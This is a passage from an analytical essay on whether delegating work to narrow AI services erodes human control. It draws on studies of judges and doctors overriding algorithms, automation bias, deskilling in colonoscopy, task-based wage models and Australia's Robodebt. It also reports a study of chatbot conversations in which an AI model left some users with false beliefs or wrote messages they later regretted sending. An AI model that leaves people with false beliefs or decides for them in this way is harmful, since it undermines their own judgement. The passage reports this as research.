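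Judges can override a tool's advice, but they don't necessarily use that power well. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform bail. Judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities grew, and releases did not rise overall. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

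By contrast, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which the judge's own decisions were better than the tool's recommendations, unless one considers a bad outcome after release much worse than unnecessary harshness. The tool may have been too harsh. *Man and machine* also reports a study of 62 judges in which only some outperformed the algorithm. Those who did may have been better at picking out relevant facts from information the algorithm lacked, such as whether a defendant was homeless.

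Control by officials is also different from control by voters. Kentucky's judges clearly controlled who went free, but their choices defeated the aim the state had set. Voters can lose control of a policy when officials ignore software as well as when they obey it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary practice. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But the comparison would miss a doctor accepting a few wrong suggestions, since that could leave the general character of the notes unchanged.

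### People who ask for a verdict

Doctors and judges review advice as part of their job, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner has no such duty and may want to be told what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a third, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

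They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or actions that depend on their values, such as ending a relationship. By their definition, people are disempowered if they end up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. Deference alone doesn't count, since a patient can sensibly defer to a doctor.

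Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the severe forms of the other two were rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Most of these conversations showed only a risk. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a message Claude wrote, for example to a former partner, and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

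In many of the cases involving actions, people let the AI both draw up the options and choose among them. They asked what to say, received a complete script, and appeared to use it unchanged. They had usually asked for this. People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when people had adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted in a way they seemed to regret. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether people are still making their own decisions, at least until they notice a problem.

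The study has limits. Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human rater's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The main sample covers one week of one company's product, and the researchers couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had changed, or the users, or which users left ratings, so the trend doesn't show that any individual came to defer more.

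### What makes approval real

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes such review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in the United States.

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies for government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, because they accept wrong outputs and also override algorithms in harmful ways. The policies also let agencies and software vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could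 go ahead only after the public approved the plan through a democratic process. In the bus example, this would mean paying less attention to the vote on three timetables and more to who sets the aim and who can refuse the service altogether.

Reviewers also need enough time to check what they approve. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which let a debt collector win because the debtor hasn't responded. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted after manual review, without an AI assistant. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced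 the amount.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the relevant lines in the filings. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Machine advice can therefore strengthen human review, but reviewers still need time. The project's research assistants took 14.1 minutes per case without AI, and cutting that by a quarter would still leave more than ten minutes, well above the court's four. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did.

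People also need *independent information*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how well people checked factual claims with various kinds of AI assistance. Showing them the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict was the only format that helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Chanda and colleagues' finding that apparently supportive citations weakened resistance to wrong answers. The difference may be because CORA's physicians read the sources after seeing its answer, when they already had a conclusion to confirm. A council could look at passenger numbers before seeing any recommendation, and ask for a sample of the timetables that the service rejected.

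*Authority to refuse* and *freedom from punishment for refusing* are different conditions, and an official can have the first without the second. A caseworker may be entitled to overrule a fraud score. But if she overrules it and the applicant turns out to be cheating, her name is on the decision. If she follows a wrong score, she can say that she followed procedure. Suppose the blame for a wrong override is five times the blame for wrongly following the score, and she believes the score is wrong with probability $p$. Overruling it exposes her to less expected blame only if

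$$p > 5(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

She will then follow scores that she thinks are probably wrong, even up to 83% likely to be wrong, without overtrusting the software. Training her to think critically about AI wouldn't change this, but sharing the blame more evenly would. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that police officers and legal professionals feared that new tools would monitor their own work, and that some responded by stalling or spoiling the data. Punishing open refusal may therefore lead people to resist in secret, which managers can't learn from.

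### Whether people keep refusing

Good conditions at the start may not be enough if people stop checking after years of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review cautions that the system was simulated, so the numbers don't apply directly to hospitals. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the trust they created.

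Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how an experiment could measure this. Let $\delta_t$ be the effect of giving someone the tool for the first time at time $t$. Let $\Delta_t$, the habituation effect, be the difference between the results of someone who has used it all along and those of someone using it for the first time at $t$. The total effect is

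$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t.$$

If a tool improves first-time users' accuracy by 12 points and habituation then lowers it by 5, a trial that measures only the total will show a gain of 7 and miss the decline. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with continued use. They note that the 2020 experiment with the judge did include a test of whether earlier cases affected later ones. The test found no effect, though it may have been too weak to detect one.

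Evidence is missing on how often people reject wrong options in consequential work, and on whether that rate falls as they keep using a service. Approval rates alone don't show this. Suppose the caseworkers in a benefits office approve 90% of draft letters in the first year and 98% in the fifth. If the share of wrong drafts has fallen from 10% to 2%, they may still be catching every one. If a tenth of the drafts are still wrong, they are catching at most a fifth of them. The office could find out by having someone independently recheck a random sample of approved letters, or by planting known errors as the researchers in Pakistan did. If caseworkers kept rejecting most wrong drafts for years, that would strongly support Drexler's view that people who choose among options remain in charge. If they rejected a steadily smaller share of wrong drafts while the drafts got no better, the service's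 drafts would increasingly determine who gets help, even though caseworkers still signed the letters.

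## Whether narrow services slow the loss

A city that hands over its work one function at a time should lose control more slowly than a city that gives everything to one capable agent. Each service takes time to install, and the city still needs people for whatever the services don't yet do. The benefits office in the first example took years to automate its decisions. An economy of such offices might also automate slowly, or it might do so quickly, because thousands of offices can buy services at once.

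### Why each service takes time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument for slow change. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share a title with the pair's 2025 essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. A few people then use the editor to make simple apps, and organisations change how they work only later. Each stage has its own limits on speed, including reliability, safety and the law, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main effects to take decades.

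Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, applies this to law firms. Someone can turn a new model into a better legal research tool fairly quickly, but persuading large numbers of firms to adopt it takes longer. A firm has to get its old files into a usable form, connect the tool to its other systems and check that the confidentiality rules allow it. Then the partners have to decide what junior lawyers should do instead. The firm would have to repeat much of this work to adopt a tool for reviewing contracts.

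Hospitals are a useful test because narrow AI reached them early. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier. That was when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. A model that finds lung nodules does one part of a radiologist's job, and somebody still has to discuss the scan with the surgeon. This is only one hospital, and nobody knows how many radiologists it would have hired without the models.

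Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having a tool from relying on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, quotes their figures: 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Their argument is partly a reply to predictions of a sudden takeover. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they think AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require an escape, and it could take decades.

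A technology that spreads slowly can still have unexpected effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the election manipulation many people predicted has not materialised, while AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise. Both surprises involved chatbots, which people could start using at home without waiting for any organisation to adapt.

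### Why narrowness may not slow things much

A service's narrowness makes it easy to buy. An insurer can test a program that reads repair invoices by running it on last year's invoices, and the worst likely result is a wrong figure that a clerk corrects. An agent with access to the payment system could go wrong in ways that no test covers, so lawyers, auditors and security staff will all want a say in whether to buy it. A council would probably debate whether to let one system run its benefits office, but it would be unlikely to debate the purchase of a document reader.

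Firms do seem to have adopted the simpler tools first. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots, while about 20% said the same of agents. Chatbots have also been on sale for longer, so the gap doesn't prove that their limits make them popular. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller companies it stayed at 22%.

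Narrowness may also matter less once AI can make new services, an ability Drexler includes in his definition of comprehensive AI services. Coding agents already do some of this. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools. A single decision was enough to count, and the answers don't show whether the homemade software was any good.

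A hypothetical example shows how much difference this could make. An insurer wants software for 20 tasks and handles them one at a time. Each task needs two months to build the software and four more to prepare the data, connect it to older systems and get legal approval, so the whole programme takes ten years. If AI cuts the building time to an afternoon, the programme still takes about six years and eight months. If the insurer can also put four tasks at a time through the later steps, it takes about 20 months.

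So cheap software removes the one-at-a-time limit only if the later steps can also run side by side. AI can help with some of them, such as writing the code that connects two systems, but it can't shorten a regulator's consultation period. Survey results from Tinkoff and colleagues suggest that the later steps still hold most firms back. Tinkoff and colleagues class 6% of respondents as high performers, whose organisations get significant value from AI and attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to it. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. Only 37% of all respondents reported any effect on profit, about the same as a year earlier.

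### A model of automation without agents

Economists can model how wages change as machines take over tasks one by one. The equations are the same whether or not the machines have aims, so the model suits an economy of non-agentic services. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used this approach to study how automation affects workers, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied AI and economic growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) draws on both to examine what happens as automation nears completion.

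They divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that machines can do every task below some threshold, which rises over time. Four quantities matter here:

- $b$ is the share of tasks that machines do.
- $K$ is machine input, in units that each do as much as one worker at any task both can do.
- $L$ is labour, the number of workers.
- $s$ is the ease of substituting one task for another. If $s$ is below 1, as Korinek and Suh generally assume, doing more of one task is a poor substitute for leaving another undone. An insurer that has processed a million invoices still can't settle a warehouse fire if nobody can inspect the warehouse.

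Suppose machines spread evenly over their tasks and people over theirs. Leaving out a constant for general productivity, output is

$$Y=\left[b^{1/s}K^{(s-1)/s}+(1-b)^{1/s}L^{(s-1)/s}\right]^{s/(s-1)}.$$

If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, then

$$\frac{\text{labour income}}{\text{machine income}}=\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^{1/s}\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{(s-1)/s}.$$

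The first factor falls as machines take over more tasks. When $s$ is below 1, the second rises as the number of machines grows, because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work scarce and valuable. With $s=0.5$, the ratio is $\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^2\times\frac{K}{L}$. The table shows four cases, with output and wages in the same units.

| Tasks machines do ($b$) | Machine input per worker ($K/L$) | Output per worker | Labour's share | Wage |
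|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 31 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 5,050 | 50.5% | 2,550 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,001 | practically zero | 1 |

At $b=1$ the formula gives labour a share of zero, because it assumes people never do the machines' tasks. Korinek and Suh allow people to compete with machines for the same pay, so labour would still get one part in 10,001.

Labour's share of income stays near half while machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing 99% of them, and wages rise enormously. When machines learn to do the last 1%, output doubles but the wage falls back to where it started, a fall that no one could have predicted from the labour share alone.

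The share holds steady in this example because machine input grows a hundredfold at each of the first two steps. Suppose instead that machines go from doing 90% of tasks to doing 99% while machine input per worker stays at 100. Labour's share drops from 55% to about 1% and the wage from 31 to about 1, although output rises by more than 80%. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation outpaces accumulation by too much, wages collapse even though some tasks still need people.

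The value of $s$ matters just as much. If $s$ were 1, labour's share would be $1-b$ no matter how many machines there were, so it would already be 10% when machines did 90% of tasks. A late, hidden collapse is therefore possible in this model but not inevitable.

Korinek and Suh simulated several automation scenarios. In one, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the others. In the baseline scenario, which reaches full automation within 20 years, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. In an aggressive scenario, which takes five years, the collapse starts in year three. In another, a burst of automation lowers wages, but they recover once enough capital has accumulated, because many harder tasks remain.

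A more exact form of the argument for narrow services is that even a very small number of unautomated tasks can keep people necessary, as long as machine input grows fast enough and people can move into those tasks.

### Who does the remaining work

The table assumes that every worker can move freely to the remaining human tasks, so a translator who loses her job can become a warehouse inspector. Suppose instead that when machines do 99% of tasks, only one worker in ten can do the rest, and the others have to compete with machines. With the same 10,000 units of machine input per worker, the formula gives labour about 91% of all income, far more than in any row of the table, but nearly all of it goes to that one worker in ten. The other nine each earn less than a hundredth of the original wage.

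So a high labour share doesn't show that most people still have bargaining power. In Korinek and Suh's model with workers of differing skill, a shrinking group of superstars can likewise earn more and more while automation makes most other people's work nearly worthless.

The other assumption is that some tasks stay human until the end, either because machines can't do them or because people choose to reserve them for humans. Korinek and Suh call the second kind "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, though the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

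Which jobs stay human matters for control. A country that kept its judges, tax officials and soldiers human would still have people who could refuse an order. Keeping waiters and masseurs instead might preserve as much in wages but give people much less protection against their government. One way a country could make this choice is through legal approval, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the limits on speed. Voters can decide that only a person may sentence someone to prison, but the economics of automation does not guarantee that rule.

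### How far firms have got

The share of firms using AI depends on how they are counted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Larger firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. In the McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but more than a third of respondents worked for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, so they don't represent businesses in general.

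Individuals seem to be ahead of firms in adopting AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The surveys ask different people different questions, but the gap between individual and firm adoption suggests that some employees use a chatbot at firms that don't report using AI. These employees have skipped the purchase, integration and legal approval. This weakens the claim that such steps slow delegation, at least for tasks that someone can do by pasting text into a chat window.

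Business use of AI is growing steadily. According to TechInformed's coverage of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms' expectations were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by 14%. Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen reports that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% over the year to September 2025, before the change.

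Firms have been slower to cut staff than they expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink the workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% said it had contributed to a decline, and two-thirds reported little or no change. For the coming year, 39% expect a decline. Respondents may be overestimating again, or the cuts may come later than they thought. Both possibilities are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though the first fits it better.

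### The labour share and productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers' share of output in American nonfarm business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy, so the figure isn't comparable with the share near 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

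AI can't explain most of the fall, because the long decline began well before generative AI. Popular Information, a newsletter, puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. GDN Online, a news site, attributes the decline to weaker unions and to manufacturing moving overseas, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently.

The latest year does look worse than average. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that the share fell 1.6% from a year before, or about 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average drop of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. Still, one year is weak evidence, particularly when the statisticians have just revised their figures going back to 2021.

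The task model gives a reason to look at productivity as well as the labour share. In the table, output per worker rises about 28-fold as machines go from doing half of tasks to doing 90%. American output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. At that rate, a 28-fold rise would take about 150 years. This is fairly good evidence that machines in the United States are not taking over tasks quickly while the labour share stays steady. If they were taking over tasks quickly and multiplying fast enough to hold up the labour share, output would be growing much faster. Without that multiplication, the labour share would probably be falling much faster.

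But the model can't rule out a slow loss or predict how long the present pace will last. It also treats the economy as a single firm with one kind of worker, so an average can hide large changes in particular occupations.

### Young workers

The clearest change so far is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations. A year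 earlier, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment grew by about 6% in their sample as a whole and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It fell most in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and held steady or grew where they use it to support their work.

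This pattern is what one would expect at the beginning of Drago and Laine's scenario, in which firms stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. But several other explanations are possible:

- *Interest rates.* Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed rising rates when the first version of the study appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for this, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.
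- *Remote work.* The gap also remained after they accounted for which jobs people can do from home.
- *Education.* The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires. This could mean that demand for graduates fell for some other reason. It could also mean that AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, in which case controlling for education would hide part of its effect.
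- *Earlier trends.* Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so at least the start of the change probably had another cause.

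The sample may also exaggerate the gap. It has too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs, and includes only firms that ADP served throughout the period. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive signs, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The best reason to think AI caused some of the gap is that the job losses are linked to the use of AI to replace tasks, a pattern that higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

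### What would favour each side

Adoption, wages and employment show how much institutions still need people, but they are much weaker evidence of how much control people have. Trelleborg's staff cuts were far too small to affect national statistics, and a caseworker who signs whatever the software drafts still counts as employed.

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if the gap for young workers stopped widening, if firms kept adding services without needing fewer people, and if productivity grew at its usual rate through the early 2030s. Hospitals that added both AI models and radiologists would be a good example, particularly if the radiologists still caught the models' mistakes.

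Their critics would have a stronger case if the gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties, or if the labour share kept falling by about a point a year while productivity growth rose well above 2.2%. A growing share of firms reporting AI-related cuts would also strengthen that case, because managers have so far predicted more cuts than they have made.

The most direct test would be to follow individual organisations and record how long each new service took to go from purchase to routine use. If an insurer needed five years for its first ten services and another five for the next ten, the narrowness of each service would still be slowing adoption. If the next ten took six months, narrowness would no longer be slowing it much.

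## Whether delegation to services can be undone

However quickly a city hands its work to services, it has less to fear if it can take the work back. Taking it back can mean different things, though:

- *Switching supplier.* The benefits office replaces its fraud-scoring program with a competitor's.
- *Returning a task to people.* Caseworkers decide again whose files to examine closely.
- *Regaining authority over the whole system.* The council can once more change what the benefits are for and see the change take effect, whoever or whatever handles the cases.

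A city can replace a supplier, return work to staff, or regain authority over decisions without doing the other two. For example, an office that changes suppliers every year still depends on software just as much, and a council could regain its authority without rehiring anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, replacement options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

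Narrow services make it easier to switch supplier for the same reason that they are easy to buy. The office can test a competitor's fraud score on last year's files and keep the old program running until it trusts the new one. An agent that had run the office for years would be harder to replace, because there might be no full list of what it did.

The narrowness of the services helps less with returning a task to people. The office can take back one task at a time, but a single task may no longer make up a job that anyone could learn or would want. Narrowness may even make authority harder to regain. If the council decides to stop counting gifts from relatives as income, it may need four suppliers to change the document reader, the fraud score, the drafting tool and the payment program, and each supplier can truthfully reply that its own product works as specified.

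### Lost skill

The most discussed evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it on some days and not on others. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

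*Augmentation or erosion?* identifies this study as the only direct evidence it found on whether clinicians get worse at working without AI. The study is observational, so something other than the AI may have changed over that winter. The later group contained more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so that difference can't explain the fall. But Zhou points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It also isn't clear whether doctors chose at random which of the later patients to examine without AI.

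Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched the screen less widely. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less far when they used such a system. That habit might also go away quickly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing reversal. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, and the difference between the first and last phases practically disappeared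 once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. So AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did clearly worse after losing it than before they had it.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. Because the experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, they may never have relied on it much. Even so, Pedersen and colleagues' explanation seems reasonable: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and the effect may fade once the AI is gone.

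In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The Norwegian results are mildly reassuring for them, but only because those doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout. Neither study covers people who stopped doing a job, or a generation that never learned it.

### Dismissed staff

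Suppose a benefits office handles 300,000 cases a month. A clerk can handle 200, so the office would need 1,500 clerks to do the work by hand, but it has kept only 50. Each clerk can train two more every six months, and the new clerks then train others. The staff triples every half-year, from 50 to 150 to 450, and after 18 months it has reached

$$50 \times 3^3 = 1{,}350.$$

That is still 150 short. With no clerks left, the office couldn't start training new ones itself. It would have to find trainers elsewhere, perhaps among retired staff or in a city that had automated less.

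These assumptions are generous, since every trainee stays and becomes a trainer. If a fifth of the staff left every six months, the number of clerks would grow by a factor of 2.4 instead of 3 in that time, reaching about 690 after 18 months.

The office also has to keep the service running in the meantime. If it switched the service off on the first day, about 4.6 million cases would pile up in 18 months, even if the clerks handled a full load of cases while training others. That is more than fifteen months' work for the whole future staff. An office that wants to leave a service because of its cost or on principle can delay the switch-off, but an office whose supplier has gone bankrupt can't.

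Two real firms found it easier to undo delegation because the people who had done the work were still available. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, that the bank was offering overtime, and that team leaders were answering the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

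By August the bank had reversed the layoffs and told Information Age that its decision had been wrong. *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes a statement to the trade publication HRD in which the bank conceded that the error "meant the roles were not redundant" and said it had apologised. This was about as easy as a reversal gets, because it involved 45 jobs, a delay of about a month, and staff who already knew the work. The bank's statement was about the jobs, so it doesn't show that people took back the calls the bot was handling.

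Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had gone much further. Its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million, according to company figures from February 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began hiring freelance customer service agents again, but otherwise still did not replace employees who left. CX Dive reports that the chatbot continued to handle two-thirds of all enquiries and that the new hiring was partly meant to replace some of Klarna's thousands of outsourced workers. So Klarna mostly changed who did the remaining third of the work, rather than taking work back from the AI. It also had thousands of people doing that work all along, so it never faced the office's problem of rebuilding from 50.

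### More work, and more that depends on it

The office may never have employed the 1,500 clerks it would now need to replace the software. Suppose it serves 300,000 households and used to review each one twice a year. That made 50,000 cases a month, which took 250 clerks. Once software made reviews nearly free, the office began reviewing every household every month. If it rehired all 250 clerks, they could handle only a sixth of the current cases.

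The office could also go back to reviewing households twice a year. It would then need only 250 clerks, and its 50 clerks could train that many within a year. Returning work to people is therefore much easier if no one would miss the extra work. Few people would miss monthly benefit reviews, but patients might well object if a hospital went back to reading fewer scans.

Other programs may also have come to depend on the service. For example, the housing office's software might read each benefit decision overnight and use it to set rents. If clerks go back to writing decisions as letters, the rents stop updating until somebody types the results into the format the software reads. Some services also depend on one another, as when a fraud score is trained on past decisions and new decisions use the fraud score. The benefits office then can't return to its earlier way of deciding cases by withdrawing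 only one of these services.

If a private firm returns work to people, rivals who keep the software may also undercut it, as Brook would undercut Ashby. That pressure depends on the software doing the job about as well for less money. When it doesn't, as the Commonwealth Bank discovered, competition can push a firm to bring people back.

### Robodebt

Australia has undone a whole system, Robodebt, which claimed money back from current and former benefit recipients, and a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) has documented how. Robodebt was rule-based automation, like Trelleborg's, and lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was not technically an AI system. The commission called it "extremely rigid", with business rules that allowed only actions defined in advance, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated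 decision-making review body*.

The commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes roughly this procedure:

1. A program compared the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared to the benefits department.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
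4. Wherever the average exceeded the income that a recipient could have on full benefits, the program assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, with the prospect of a 10% penalty on top.

The third step was the main flaw. For example, a student might earn A\$2,000 a fortnight in a full-time job for the first half of the tax year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would spread her A\$26,000 across all 26 fortnights at A\$1,000 each, so the program would treat her as working while she claimed benefits. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and the Department of Social Services' own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law.

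Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. But the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

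Some people got their own debts cancelled long before the scheme ended, because members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in a number of cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. So people could get a decision reversed without regaining any authority over the system that made it.

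Two challenges in the Federal Court changed that in 2019. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data couldn't support a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, the government announced it would no longer raise debts on such data alone, and it soon settled the second case, accepting a court declaration to the same effect. The following year it promised to refund the money. It repaid A\$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A\$1.751 billion in debts.

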